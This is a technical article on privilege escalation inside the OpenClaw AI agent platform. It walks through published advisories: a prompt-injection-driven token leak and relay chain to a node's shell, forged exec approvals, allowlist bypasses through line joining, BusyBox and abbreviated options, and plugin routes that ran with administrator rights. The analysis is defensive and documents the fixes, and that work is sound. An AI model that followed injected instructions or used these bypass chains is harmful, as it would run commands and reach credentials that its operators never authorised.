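# Privilege escalation between the components of AI agent platforms

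## The parts of an agent platform and the authority each holds

An AI agent platform is software that connects a language model to tools, so that the model's output can run commands, edit files, operate a web browser or send messages. It usually consists of several programs. The gateway runs all the time, authenticates callers, holds passwords and keys, and routes requests between the other programs. Tools may run in a sandbox, which is a restricted environment such as a container or virtual machine. They may also run on a node, which is a second machine or phone that takes commands from the gateway. The agent may also control a browser, and plugins add code to the platform.

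These components hold different rights and accept requests from each other. Privilege escalation happens when a caller gets the system to do something the caller has no right to do. On an agent platform, if a component with few rights can send requests to one with more, and the second does not check on whose behalf it is acting, an attacker who controls the first can escalate without stealing a password. A trust boundary is a line where this check is needed because the two sides hold different rights.

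OpenClaw is an open-source platform of this kind with an unusually large public record of flaws. It appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot, became Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, and became OpenClaw on January 29. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) counted 470 advisories (published notices of vulnerabilities) for the platform between January 31 and April 15, 2026.

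OSV's *CVE-2026-35621* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a small escalation. In OpenClaw versions before 2026.3.24, a caller with permission to send messages, but not to administer the gateway, could use a chat command to change the list of people allowed to contact the agent. The gateway was correct to accept the message, but the code behind the chat command failed to check the caller's rights again.

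### One request, from the chat message to the command

Suppose the operator of an OpenClaw gateway (the person who controls it) messages the agent on Telegram and asks it to run a project's tests and report the failures.

The message first reaches a channel adapter, the part of the platform that handles Telegram. The sender supplies no OpenClaw credential, so the adapter has only the sender identity that Telegram reports. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, the adapter looks up that identity in an allowlist, works out which session (one continuing conversation, with its own history) the message belongs to, and puts the message in the gateway's queue. If the operator requires approval for new senders, OpenClaw gives an unknown sender a code and does not pass the message to the agent.

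After that check, the sender's identity matters much less. Under OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the authority the operator gave that agent. By default, a colleague on the allowlist can have the agent run the same commands as the operator can. One exception, described in OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, is the tool that reads the gateway's configuration, which only the owner can use because the configuration can contain secrets.

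Other callers, such as the command-line program, the web interface or a phone app, connect to the gateway directly and have to log in. In OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol handshake*, the gateway first sends the client a random value. The client signs it with the device's private key and sends back the signature, a token or password, a role and the scopes it is requesting. The gateway replies with the role and scopes it grants. A new device must first be paired, which means that someone approves it and the gateway issues it a token for later connections, though OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* allows automatic approval for connections from the same machine.

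A client's connection role determines whether it controls the gateway or does work for it. A client with the operator role can read status, send messages and change settings. A client with the node role lets the gateway use features of its machine, such as a shell or a camera.

A scope is a named permission that limits what an operator connection may ask for. OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* defines ten:

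- `operator.read` covers status, lists, logs and session history.
- `operator.write` includes that and adds sending messages, invoking tools and relaying ordinary commands to nodes.
- `operator.admin` includes every other scope, and changes to the configuration require it.
- The remaining seven are narrower, for instance `operator.pairing` for managing devices and `operator.approvals` for answering requests to run a command.

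Each route (an address or method that a caller can invoke on the gateway) requires a scope, which the gateway determines from the request before any other code runs. Some requests also need a second check by the code behind the route. For example, sending a chat message requires `operator.write`, but a message that contains a command to change the configuration also requires `operator.admin`. CVE-2026-35621 was a failure of this second check.

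OpenClaw treats anyone who presents the gateway's shared token as a trusted operator. On several web routes, OpenClaw restores the full default set of scopes even if the caller asked for fewer, so a program that holds the token cannot give up rights on those routes.

In the test example, the gateway's agent runtime assembles a prompt from the message, the conversation so far and any skills (folders of instructions that extend what the agent can do). It sends the prompt to the model provider, using the operator's account there. The model returns text and a tool call, in this case a request to run the test command. The model holds no credentials or scopes, but its output directs programs that hold many of both.

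Prompt injection takes advantage of this. It is text in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, that the model follows as if it were an instruction. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that the runtime then has no way to distinguish the resulting tool calls from the ones the operator intended. OpenClaw itself tells operators to assume that an attacker can manipulate the model, and to limit the damage in advance by deciding who may talk to the agent and where it may act.

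Some tools call the gateway in turn, for example to list sessions, without logging in a second time. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol*, tools that run inside the gateway send requests straight to its router and keep the method scopes and the agent's authority. This saves a connection, but the gateway's own code must pass the caller's rights correctly from one function to the next. If a step drops those rights or substitutes broader ones, there is no handshake to catch the mistake.

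According to OpenClaw's *Exec tool*, the test command can run in the sandbox, on the gateway's own machine or on a node. The automatic setting picks the sandbox if one is active and the gateway's machine otherwise. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* states that sandboxing is off by default. On a fresh installation, then, the tests run on the gateway's machine without an approval prompt.

A command there runs beside the gateway's configuration and stored credentials. It also receives any plain environment values the operator has put in the shared store, and the agent's GitHub login if the operator has set one up. OpenClaw has a proxy that gives the command a placeholder instead of a secret key and inserts the real key only in the outgoing web request, but this too is off by default. OpenClaw treats anyone who can modify the gateway's state directory as a trusted operator. With ordinary file permissions,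 an injected instruction that reaches this shell can probably modify that directory, and so has operator-level authority.

The sandbox has far fewer rights. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* explains that the gateway stays on the host and only the tools move into the sandbox. The default container has no network access, a read-only system disk and a user without root rights. It does not receive the shared environment values or the GitHub login, and it has no access to the agent's normal workspace. To run the tests there, the operator would have to give it access to the workspace, and perhaps to the network if the tests download anything. Each of these settings restores some authority. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* also describes an "elevated" mode in which shell commands run outside the sandbox, on the gateway's machine or a node, if the operator permits it.

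If the command goes to a node, the gateway forwards it, without the shared environment values, over the connection that the node opened. According to OpenClaw's *Run a node host*, the node has its own device key and a token for the node role. The command runs with the rights of the node program on that machine. The node makes the last check locally, using exec approvals, which are rules or human decisions that allow a particular command to run on a host. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the general policy and the allowlist must both permit the command and, where configured, a human must approve it. The node's default is again to allow everything without asking.

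When a request needs a web page, the agent uses another kind of credential, the login stored in a browser profile. OpenClaw runs a separate profile for the agent through a small service inside the gateway, or can attach to the user's own signed-in Chrome. In either case, if the profile is signed in to the user's mail account, the mail provider treats the agent's actions as the user's. OpenClaw's *Browser control risks* therefore equates browser control on a remote gateway with operator access to whatever the profile can reach.

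### The confused deputy

When the operating system runs the test command, it checks the rights of a process but has no record of who sent the Telegram message. This gap between who makes a request and whose rights are used to carry it out is still called the confused deputy problem, the name Hardy gave it in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988.

Hardy worked with a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The company had also modified the compiler to collect usage statistics in its own directory, and had given it permission to write to any file there for that purpose. The billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and named it as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output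 replaced the billing records.

The user had no right to change the billing file. The compiler had that right only so that it could write statistics. It had authority from both the user who ran it and the licence, and could not specify which to use for a given write. A program with high privileges, like this compiler, becomes a confused deputy when a caller who lacks those privileges induces it to use them. A lecture at UT Austin about the same compiler attributes the problem to ambient authority, the rights a program holds regardless of the request.

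Hardy rejected the idea of having the compiler refuse certain file names, because the billing file was only one of many sensitive files and some users had legitimate reasons to write to that directory. The company added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. A user would pass the compiler a capability for the debugging file, but could not pass one for the billing file without already having it.

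An agent can end up in the compiler's position when an operator asks it to summarize a web page and the page contains text telling it to post a private file somewhere. The shell tool can read the file because the operator can, so the operating system's check succeeds, as it did at Tymshare. The agent's case is harder in one respect, because a programmer could review every place where the compiler opened a file, whereas a model composes new requests from whatever it has read. The page's text and the operator's request are also in the same prompt.

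In Hardy's account, the compiler's output code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became unsafe when the company granted the licence. A tool or route on an agent platform can likewise become unsafe, without any change to its own code, when someone connects it to a component with more rights.

OpenClaw contains both kinds of design. A session key, like a Tymshare file name, selects a conversation but, according to OpenClaw, authorizes nothing, so every piece of code that accepts one needs a separate authorization check. Cloud workers, rented machines that run a session's coding work, are closer to Hardy's remedy. They connect under a third role with a short-lived credential tied to one environment. The gateway accepts only five methods from them, which limits the requests an attacker could make after taking over a worker.

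### What control of each component is worth

The gateway is the most valuable target. Suwansathit and colleagues observe that whoever compromises it gains access to every component it mediates. They place 121 of their 470 advisories at its connection interface, more than at any other surface.

| Component | What it can do | Whose requests it accepts | What an attacker gains by controlling it |
|---|---|---|---|
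| Gateway | Run agents, use stored credentials, send commands to the other components | Paired devices, holders of the shared token, approved chat senders, its own tools and plugins | The credentials, and whatever the other components can reach |
| Plugin | Anything the gateway's process can do | The gateway, and callers of any routes the plugin adds | The same as control of the gateway |
| Sandbox | Run tools on the files and network that the operator exposes to it | The gateway | Those files and that network; the host only if isolation fails |
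| Node | Run shell commands; use a camera, screen or location | The gateway, subject to the node's own exec approvals | That machine, and a way to put text in front of the gateway's model |
| Browser session | Read websites and act on them | The gateway's browser service and approved browser connections | Every account signed in on that profile |

Plugins run in the gateway's process, so no boundary separates them from its memory and keys. Scopes can limit who calls a plugin's routes, but they do not restrict what the plugin's code can do.

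The gateway and its nodes can influence each other. OpenClaw lets a connected node publish skills and tool descriptions, and the gateway adds the skills to what its agents read until the node disconnects. The operator can turn this off. However, the gateway treats a node's list of its own abilities as an unverified claim and applies an allowlist before using any of them.

### One trust boundary per gateway

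OpenClaw's declared model places most of these components within the same trust boundary. Each gateway supports one such boundary, for either a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. People who do not trust each other need separate gateways, preferably under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines. OpenClaw treats plugins as trusted code and nodes as operator-level execution, so any action on a paired node counts as the operator's action. Approving a node that offers shell commands therefore requires `operator.admin`.

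OpenClaw claims only a limited purpose for much of what looks like access control inside the gateway. An operator can assign named roles that restrict a teammate's connections and can force that teammate's sessions into a sandbox, but OpenClaw describes the roles as "collaboration guardrails" and recommends separate gateways for tenants. Exec approvals help an operator avoid unintended commands, but OpenClaw does not offer them as protection against a hostile user. By default, any agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can read and message every other agent's sessions on the gateway.

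The trust model also determines which reports OpenClaw accepts as vulnerabilities, though not everyone agrees with its criteria. The project closes reports of prompt injection unless the attack also bypasses a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. It regards shell commands that run without an approval prompt as intended behaviour under the default settings. It does accept reports that an outsider can get in without authentication or that a sandboxed tool can reach the host.

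Scopes are harder to classify. Callers with `operator.write` and `operator.admin` are inside the same boundary, and the documentation also calls scopes a guardrail. Yet CVE-2026-35621, which involved only an escalation from `operator.write` to `operator.admin`, was rated high severity (7.1 out of 10) and fixed.

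## Gateway and remote nodes: commands crossing in both directions

The gateway relays commands to a node, such as running a build on a second computer or reading a phone's location. The node sends back events, such as a notification, a voice transcript or a report that a command has finished. Some of these events start an agent run on the gateway. OpenClaw treats the gateway and node as "one operator trust domain with different roles".

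Each node keeps its exec approvals, the last check on a command from the gateway, in its own file. The file holds a security setting (refuse every command, accept only those on an allowlist, or accept everything), a setting for when to ask a human, and the allowlist. If a command needs a human decision, the gateway records a request, someone with the `operator.approvals` scope answers it, and the gateway sends the answer to the node along with the command. Several of the early flaws came from keeping the rules on the node while routing the answers through the gateway.

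### From a tool call to a node's shell

Suwansathit and colleagues describe three faults in versions before 2026.2.14 that together let someone who could influence an agent's tool calls run commands on a node. They infer this chain of faults by comparing the code before and after the patches.

The chain starts with two parts of OpenClaw that let the caller choose which gateway to connect to. One opens connections for outgoing messages and the other for the agent's tools. The option is presumably for operators whose gateway runs on another machine, and it does no harm when the operator types the address. In a tool call, though, the model supplies the address, and the model may be following text from a web page. The code relied on callers to name only safe hosts, a convention that nothing enforced.

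The client then disclosed the gateway's token by sending it during the handshake. Sending the token is reasonable when the server is the operator's own gateway, but the client also sent it when a tool call named a different server. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, the attacker only had to get the agent to attempt a connection. Much like Hardy's compiler at Tymshare, the client used its own credential on a target that somebody else had named.

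With the token, the attacker could connect to the real gateway as an operator and use `node.invoke`, the relay that forwards commands to nodes. These included two commands for reading and replacing a node's exec approvals, the rules for which commands the node may run. The assumption was that a caller who may run commands on a node may also edit these rules. This is harmless on a node that accepts every command, because the caller gains nothing by editing the rules. But on a node with an allowlist, a caller who may request commands can run only those on the list. The relay let the attacker add a program to the list and then have the node run it.

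Each patch removed one of these assumptions. The code for outgoing messages stopped accepting an address from agents and other backend callers, and used the configured gateway instead. The tool code began to allow only the gateway's own machine on the configured port and any remote gateway that the operator has configured, and it raises an error instead of connecting to any other address. According to the advisory for this fault, OSV's *GHSA-g6q9-8fvw-f7rf* (2026), the check also refuses unexpected protocols and addresses with embedded credentials.

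OpenClaw's *fix(gateway): block node.invoke exec approvals* fixed the relay by removing the two approval commands from the list and making the gateway explicitly reject them and point to the separate methods for managing a node's approvals. A test in the same patch connects with only `operator.write`, tries to replace a node's approvals through the relay, and checks that the node never receives the request. According to the changelog in OpenClaw's *docs*, the address check and the relay block both shipped in release 2026.2.14, though different researchers had reported the two bugs.

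The relay fault is well documented, because its patch and test are public, but the token theft is less certain. The OSV advisory rates the address fault 7.6 out of 10 but does not mention the token. It describes a milder effect, in which the gateway's machine attempts connections it should not make and may reveal which hosts on a private network respond. According to the advisory, only operators and trusted automation can trigger these tool calls in typical setups, whereas Suwansathit and colleagues call the chain unauthenticated. Prompt injection probably explains much of this difference, because an outsider whose text reaches the model may be able to trigger the tool call without logging in.

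They cite two advisories for the chain, but both describe other faults. OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026) concerns the gateway's browser control page, and GHSA-gv46-4xfq-jv58 concerns forged approvals.

A later advisory makes the token theft more plausible. In July 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) described another path by which OpenClaw could send gateway credentials to an address the model supplied. This is essentially the same mistake in a different piece of code, but it is narrower because the address had to be on the local machine. The attacker would presumably need a program listening there.

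Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that OpenClaw needs a single policy check covering a request's whole path, from the model's tool call to the node's shell, because separate checks in each layer miss chains like this one. They may be too pessimistic about local fixes, since blocking either the address choice or the relay's approval commands was enough to break this chain. However, the July advisory supports their argument, because the February check protected only the functions that used it, and another function forwarded credentials without it.

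A stolen token is still useful to an attacker because several of OpenClaw's web routes accept the token alone. Under the current rules, a client that connects over the network with the token must also pair its device before it can use the gateway's main connection.

### Approvals that a caller could forge

GHSA-gv46-4xfq-jv58 is a different fault in the same relay. After someone approves a command, the gateway marks the request as approved by adding internal fields, and the node skips its own approval step. According to Averlon's *GHSA-gv46-4xfq-jv58*, which reproduces the advisory, the gateway also forwarded any such fields the caller had put in the request. A caller with `operator.write` could therefore mark a command as already approved, and the node would run it without anyone's approval.

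Averlon lists the flaw at the maximum severity of 10, and OSV's *CVE-2026-28466* rates it 9.4. The flaw mattered most to operators who had turned on approvals and relied on them. With today's defaults, a node accepts every command without asking for approval, so a caller with `operator.write` doesn't need to forge one.

Since version 2026.2.14, the gateway removes approval fields from the caller's input and adds them back only if the request refers to a valid approval on record and matches the context of that record. Each approval is tied to the device that requested it, so another client that learns the approval's identifier cannot use it. The device keeps the same identity when it reconnects, so it can still use its approval after a dropped connection. The gateway also forwards only a fixed set of parameters for shell commands, which prevents a caller from adding another internal field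 that the node might act on.

The advisory recommended that operators who could not upgrade immediately block shell commands at the gateway or set the node to refuse them. It also recommended that anyone who suspected a leak replace their gateway credentials, since the attack required a valid login.

Users without approval rights could also answer approval requests. NVD's *CVE-2026-28473* (2026), from the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in versions before 2026.2.2 that let a client with `operator.write`, but without `operator.approvals`, approve or deny commands through a chat command. The chat command sent the answer through an internal client with more rights than the user, making that client a confused deputy.

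Tying an approval to a device also leaves open what exactly the person approved. Several other advisories concern a detail that could differ between the approval and the run:

- An approval did not name its target node, so someone could reuse it on another node under the same gateway (OSV's *GHSA-6x2m-hqfw-hvpj* (2026)).
- Before version 2026.2.26, a caller could reuse an approval with different environment variables, which can change what a program does (GitLab's *GHSA-cjq8-m7wj-xmq9* (2026)).
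- Before 2026.2.14, a node could check one version of a command and execute another, because the request carried the command in two forms that did not have to match (NVD's *CVE-2026-26325*).
- Before 2026.3.11, the approval screen could show shell text extracted from the command instead of the full command that would run (OSV's *CVE-2026-32971* (2026)).
- With some script runners, an attacker could get approval for a harmless script and then rewrite the file before it ran (OSV's *GHSA-qc36-x95h-7j53*).

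Most of these needed a particular setup. For instance, the mismatch between the two forms of a command affected only nodes that used an allowlist and asked a human to approve anything not on it. Default installations were unaffected, again because they had no approvals to bypass.

When OpenClaw creates an approval request for a node, it now prepares and stores a plan of the run. Once someone approves, the gateway uses the stored plan and rejects any later change to the command, the working directory or the session. If the command runs a script, OpenClaw also ties the approval to that file, and refuses the run if it cannot identify exactly one local file. These checks do not cover everything a program might load once it starts.

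### Why matching the text of a command failed

An allowlist has to recognise commands that the operator has already accepted. OpenClaw did this by analysing the command's text. Suwansathit and colleagues place 77 of their 470 advisories in this part of the system. They examine three bypasses that OpenClaw patched between February 22 and 24, 2026, and find in all three that a command's text does not reliably show what the command will do.

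Commands could bypass OpenClaw's checks in three ways. First, a shell transforms text before acting on it, for example by joining two lines into one, so the pieces that OpenClaw checked were not always the pieces that the shell ran. Second, some programs contain many others. BusyBox bundles a large set of standard Unix tools, including a shell, in one file, and its first argument selects the tool. If an operator permanently approved BusyBox for one shell task, the approval covered almost any later command. Third, many programs accept shortened forms of their options, so a rule that banned an option by its full name missed the abbreviation.

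With the patches, OpenClaw refuses commands that join lines in this way, identifies the tool that BusyBox would start, and expands shortened options before checking them. The BusyBox patch needed a new module because the existing code recognised only a fixed list of programs that launch other programs. That list has kept growing, and the release notes in *npm openclaw 2026.3.31* describe similar fixes for four macOS programs that can launch others. The notes also describe the removal of two families of text-processing tools, awk and sed, from the fast path for low-risk commands.

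Suwansathit and colleagues propose that OpenClaw either interpret commands as the shell would or run approved commands without a shell, passing the program name and its arguments separately. Running without a shell looks more dependable, because OpenClaw would no longer have to predict the shell's behaviour. It would not solve the whole problem, because BusyBox would still select a tool from its first argument and other programs would still accept shortened options.

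### From a node to the gateway

A client with the node role can call far fewer gateway methods than an operator can. It can call `node.event`, which nodes use to report what has happened on their machine. Up to version 2026.3.28, a node could also use this method to request an agent run, and the gateway gave that run unrestricted access to its tools. The node could therefore instruct the agent to use tools that the node could not call itself.

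OSV's *CVE-2026-41378* (2026) classes this flaw as a privilege escalation that ends in code execution. An attacker who had taken over a paired phone or build machine could exploit the flaw to run commands through the gateway, and from there could probably reach the operator's stored credentials and other nodes.

According to OSV's *GHSA-gjm7-hw8f-73rq* (2026), the maintainers accepted the report but considered a critical rating overstated, because the attacker must already control a trusted, paired node. They rated the flaw high instead. On version 4 of the standard severity scale, the flaw scores 8.7 in the advisory and 7.7 in the CVE record. The scores differ for a similar reason, as the only input that varies is whether the attack depends on particular conditions in the target's setup.

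The attack requires a paired node, which makes it less likely but has little bearing on the damage it could do. A node may well be easier to compromise than the gateway if it is a phone that travels or a build machine that runs other people's code. OpenClaw places gateway and node in one trust domain, but the maintainers still accepted the report because the agent run had broader access than the methods open to a node. As with the scopes in CVE-2026-35621, OpenClaw treated the limits of a role as worth enforcing inside that domain.

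Version 2026.3.31 limits agent runs that start from a node to a smaller set of tools. The release notes list this as a breaking change because some operators' automations, such as an agent that reacts to phone notifications, relied on the broader access.

The same release fixed a related inheritance problem. When a command finished on a node, its output could start a run in one of the owner's sessions. The gateway gave that run the rights of the session receiving the result, including access to tools reserved for the owner. The gateway now limits these runs to non-owner tools, whoever owns the session.

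OpenClaw also had to restrict which clients could send node events. According to OSV's *GHSA-rv2q-f2h5-6xmg* (2026), before version 2026.2.22 a client with only the shared gateway token could connect as a node without pairing a device, and its events could trigger agent runs. The fix requires a device identity for every node connection, even when the token is correct.

A genuine node could still send false reports. OffSeq's *GHSA-3c6j-hq33-3jv4* describes a flaw in versions before 2026.5.18 that let a paired node report the progress or result of a command the gateway had never sent it. The gateway accepted these reports because it checked who sent them but not whether they matched an authorised request.

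These fixes do not make a node's output trustworthy. If an operator asks an agent to run tests on a node, the agent has to read the result, and a compromised node can inject an instruction into it. The operator started that run, so the limit on node-started runs probably does not apply. The agent's tool policy and sandbox then determine what it can do next.

### Approving a node and its commands

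OpenClaw's *Node pairing* describes two separate approvals. Device pairing lets a machine connect in the node role. Capability approval then determines which of the machine's commands the gateway may use.

Until version 2026.3.31, device pairing was enough to expose a node's commands. OSV's *GHSA-xj9w-5r6q-x6v4* (2026) records this as a high-severity flaw, also known as CVE-2026-41352. The gateway now blocks all of a new node's commands until the operator approves them and discards any that arrive before then, so they cannot run later.

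Approving a device as a node requires `operator.admin`. For the second approval, the gateway works out the necessary scopes from the commands that the node declares:

| Commands the node declares | Scopes the approver needs |
|---|---|
| None | `operator.pairing` |
| Ordinary commands, such as reading a location | `operator.pairing` and `operator.write` |
| High-risk commands: running or locating programs, controlling a browser, listing folders, or reading and changing exec approvals | `operator.pairing` and `operator.admin` |

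Manually approving a device already requires an administrator, so the two lower levels are useful mainly when a different teammate handles the commands or a node's commands change later.

Using a command can require less authority than approving it. In OpenClaw, once an administrator has approved shell commands on a node, anyone with `operator.write` on that gateway can send them, subject to the node's own exec approvals. By contrast, relaying browser control or a folder listing to a node requires `operator.admin` each time.

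Under OpenClaw's *Node command policy*, the gateway allows a command only if the node declared it when connecting, the operator approved it for that node, and the gateway's allowlist includes it. The default allowlist depends on the platform. For an iPhone, it includes listing the cameras, reading the location, searching contacts and fetching the latest photos. Sensitive commands, such as taking a new photo, recording the screen or sending a text message, stay blocked until the operator adds them to the gateway's configuration.

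Shell commands on macOS, Windows and Linux are not on the default list, but they become available when the operator approves a request that declares them. An operator can still block any command with a deny list, which overrides every other setting. The deny list matches only the names of node commands, so it can turn off shell access entirely but cannot block one dangerous shell command and allow the rest.

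After these checks, the node applies its exec approvals. They can be stricter or looser than the gateway's policy, and changing one does not change the other.

### Automatic pairing

OpenClaw can approve some nodes without asking anyone. One method, on by default, uses SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to another machine. When a new node requests pairing from a private network address, the gateway tries to log in to the node's machine, reads the device identity and public key stored there, and approves the request only if both match exactly. This works only if the gateway's user account can already log in without a password and has a trusted record of the machine's SSH key.

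A successful check also approves the first set of commands that the node declares, including shell commands. OpenClaw reasons that the match proves the node is running under the operator's account on a machine the operator owns, which is what a person would confirm in a manual approval. However, the check cannot show that the machine is free of malware, and an attacker who already controls the account could probably pass it. The automatic approval also lets a desktop machine with default settings go from its first connection to accepting any shell command without a human decision.

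The other method, which is off by default, approves devices by network address. The operator has to list the trusted addresses or ranges. It approves only the device, so someone still has to approve the commands. The stricter treatment makes sense because an address shows where a connection comes from but does not identify the machine or its owner.

Both methods apply only to a new node that requests no operator scopes. They cannot approve a browser, a change of role or a later expansion of a node's commands. OpenClaw rejects reports that treat either method as a vulnerability in itself. It notes that the SSH check always requires the matching key, so being on the right network or reachable over SSH is not enough.

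An administrator can also create a setup code for a new node. The code works once and expires after ten minutes. Using it approves both the device and its first set of commands, so the administrator approves those commands before seeing which ones the node will declare.

### A phone that later asks for a shell

Suppose a phone on the operator's home network connects to the gateway for the first time, without a setup code. It declares two commands, one that lists its cameras and one that takes a photo. The gateway cannot log in to the phone over SSH, and the operator has not listed any trusted addresses, so a person must review the request. Device requests expire after five minutes, and only someone with `operator.admin` can approve this one.

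After the approval, the phone can connect, but its commands do not work yet. The gateway creates a separate request for them. Both count as ordinary commands, so a teammate with `operator.pairing` and `operator.write` can approve them. The agent can then list the phone's cameras, but it cannot take a photo until an administrator adds that command to the gateway's allowlist and the phone's operating system lets the app use the camera.

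Months later, the phone reconnects and declares shell commands as well, so the gateway stores a new request. While the request is pending, the camera commands still work but the shell commands do not. The teammate who approved the camera cannot approve this request, because approving shell commands requires `operator.admin`. The device request expired after five minutes if nobody approved it, but this one stays until someone approves or rejects it, or until the phone changes what it declares.

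The administrator has good reason to be suspicious. OpenClaw lists shell commands only for desktop systems, and iPhone nodes do not implement them, according to a comment in the February relay patch. The phone may be running a modified app, or an attacker may control it. Even if the administrator approves the request, the gateway's platform policy should block the commands unless someone also adds them to the allowlist by hand. The phone could try to present itself as a Linux machine, but a remote device must be approved again if its platform details change.

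Approving the shell commands would let the gateway's callers run commands on the phone, but it would not give the phone any new scopes on the gateway. The `operator.admin` requirement therefore mainly protects the phone from people with lower scopes. A compromised phone could still benefit from the approval, because the agent might send it commands that contain private information and would then read whatever output the phone returned.

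The same request would be ordinary on a laptop, and the administrator's approval would make the shell commands available. The laptop's own exec approvals would then be the only remaining check. They accept everything by default, so an operator who wants a person to review each command has to change that default before approving the request.

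## Plugin routes that ran with administrator rights

Plugins often need to receive outside requests, such as a chat platform's notice of a new message. OpenClaw's *Plugin SDK infrastructure registration* lists web routes, gateway methods and background services among the things a plugin can add to the gateway. A web route has an address and a handler, the function that answers requests to that address. The handler runs inside the gateway's process and can call the gateway's own functions, so the gateway needs a rule that sets whose rights apply to those calls.

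OpenClaw's *Gateway routes* requires each plugin route to declare how it authenticates callers. On a gateway-authenticated route, the gateway checks the caller's login before the handler runs, while on a plugin-authenticated route it passes the request straight to the handler, which must check the caller itself. Plugin authentication exists for webhooks, which are requests that an outside service sends automatically when something happens. Such a service has no gateway login, and the operator would not want to give it one, so it typically signs each request with a secret that it shares with the plugin.

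Anyone who can reach the gateway can run the handler of a plugin-authenticated route. This does little harm if the handler has no rights in the gateway until it has checked the sender. But in March and April 2026, OpenClaw published four advisories about plugin routes whose handlers received more rights than their callers had. The severity ratings in this section are the maintainers' own.

| Advisory | What the caller held | What the handler received | Severity | Fixed in |
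|---|---|---|---|---|
| GHSA-xw77-45gv-p728 | No login | `operator.admin`, `operator.approvals` and `operator.pairing` | Critical (9.4) | 2026.3.11 |
| CVE-2026-35669 | Any gateway login | Scopes that included `operator.admin` | High (8.6) | 2026.3.25 |
| CVE-2026-41394 | No login | `operator.write` | Medium | 2026.3.31 |
| CVE-2026-42429 | `operator.read` | `operator.write` | Low (2.0) | 2026.4.8 |

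### An invented administrator

OpenClaw version 2026.3.7 gave plugins functions for starting and managing subagents, which are agents that do part of a task for another agent. These functions sent their requests through the gateway's ordinary router, which checks the scopes of the client making the request. According to OpenClaw's *fix(gateway): propagate real gateway client into plugin subagent runtime*, the code replaced the real caller with a made-up client that always held `operator.admin`, `operator.approvals` and `operator.pairing`.

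On a plugin-authenticated route, a stranger's request could therefore trigger actions reserved for administrators. Averlon's *GHSA-xw77-45gv-p728* lists deleting sessions, reading session data and starting agent runs as possible results. The router's scope check worked, but it checked the invented client instead of the person who sent the request.

The attack still required the operator to have a plugin whose route handler called the subagent functions without first verifying the sender. OSV's *CVE-2026-32916* (2026), which scores the same flaw 9.2 on a newer scale, also records that the attack requires particular conditions in the target's setup.

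The fix in 2026.3.11 passes along the real client when one is available. A web request has no connected client, so the gateway still creates one for it, but with scopes that depend on the type of route. The patch gave plugin-authenticated routes `operator.write` and left gateway-authenticated routes with the three administrative scopes. In one of its tests, an unauthenticated request reaches a handler that tries to delete a session, and the router rejects the deletion because `operator.admin` is missing.

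### Three further corrections

CVE-2026-35669 covers the scopes that the patch left on gateway-authenticated routes. Any caller who could log in received `operator.admin` inside the handler, whatever scopes the caller held. OSV's *GHSA-qm2m-28pf-hgjw* (2026) states that the fix keeps these scopes to a minimum and preserves the caller's limits. NVD's *CVE-2026-35669* (2026) lists a severity score of 8.7, and the maintainers scored the flaw 8.6.

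The flaw probably made little difference to someone with the gateway's shared token, because OpenClaw already treats that person as a trusted operator. It mattered on gateways that could distinguish between callers, such as those behind a trusted proxy, a web server that logs people in and passes their identity to the gateway. The proxy can also send a header listing the scopes for the request.

OpenClaw then removed the `operator.write` scope that plugin-authenticated routes had kept. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-32214 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) reproduces the maintainers' assessment that the flaw is narrow because it affects only plugins that use privileged functions before authenticating the sender, but it also lists a high severity score of 8.2. The maintainers' lower rating makes sense if few plugins behave this way. On a gateway with such a plugin, the damage could still be serious,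 because `operator.write` is enough to start an agent, and by default an agent can run shell commands on the gateway's machine without approval.

In CVE-2026-42429, a plugin's handler received `operator.write` even if a trusted proxy declared that the caller's request carried only `operator.read`. The flaw's severity ratings differ widely. OSV's *GHSA-4f8g-77mw-3rxc* (2026) gives the maintainers' score of 2.0, NVD's *CVE-2026-42429* (2026) lists 6.0 on the same scale, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42429* (2026) lists 7.1 on an older scale.

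The maintainers' score is based on an attacker with local access who can do limited damage to data, while the 6.0 is based on an attack over the network that does serious damage. The maintainers also point to OpenClaw's trust model, which has a single boundary per gateway. The low score seems fair for a single operator. A team had more reason to worry if it relied on its proxy to give some people read-only access and had installed a plugin with a route that could make changes.

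### Why the fault came back

OpenClaw had already removed a similar shortcut in February. Until then, an agent's tool calls reached the gateway with administrator scopes by default. According to the changelog in OpenClaw's *fix*, the change gave each call only the scope its method needs. GitHub's *GHSA-2hm8-rqrm-xfjq* (2026) records that, as part of this work, the developers moved the required scopes into one table and added tests to keep every core method in it. The changes shipped in version 2026.2.19.

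The table specifies which scope each method requires, but not which scopes a caller should have. New code could still give the router a made-up caller with administrator rights and pass every check. The plugin functions in 2026.3.7 did this about two weeks later.

The March patch then assigned scopes by route type instead of working them out from the caller. The next three advisories each describe a caller whose assigned scopes were too broad. The patch's test required that an unauthenticated request receive `operator.write`, which OpenClaw classed as a vulnerability three weeks later. The reason given in a code comment is that webhooks should still be able to use subagent functions that do not need an administrator. OpenClaw probably narrowed the scopes in steps to avoid breaking existing plugins.

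Callers could also reach functions above their level without using web routes. Before version 2026.3.1, a caller with `operator.write` could start an agent run and have the agent use tools reserved for the owner, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw's authorization mismatch allowed write-scope agent runs to reach owner-only tools* (2026). Corgea's *OpenClaw* describes a similar gap in CVE-2026-53818, where an internal connection for MCP, a standard for connecting tools to models, could bypass the rules for owner-only tools.

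The current rules for plugin routes depend on how the caller logged in:

| Route and caller | Scopes the handler starts with |
|---|---|
| Plugin-authenticated, any caller | None |
| Gateway-authenticated, shared token or any other login except a trusted proxy | `operator.write` |
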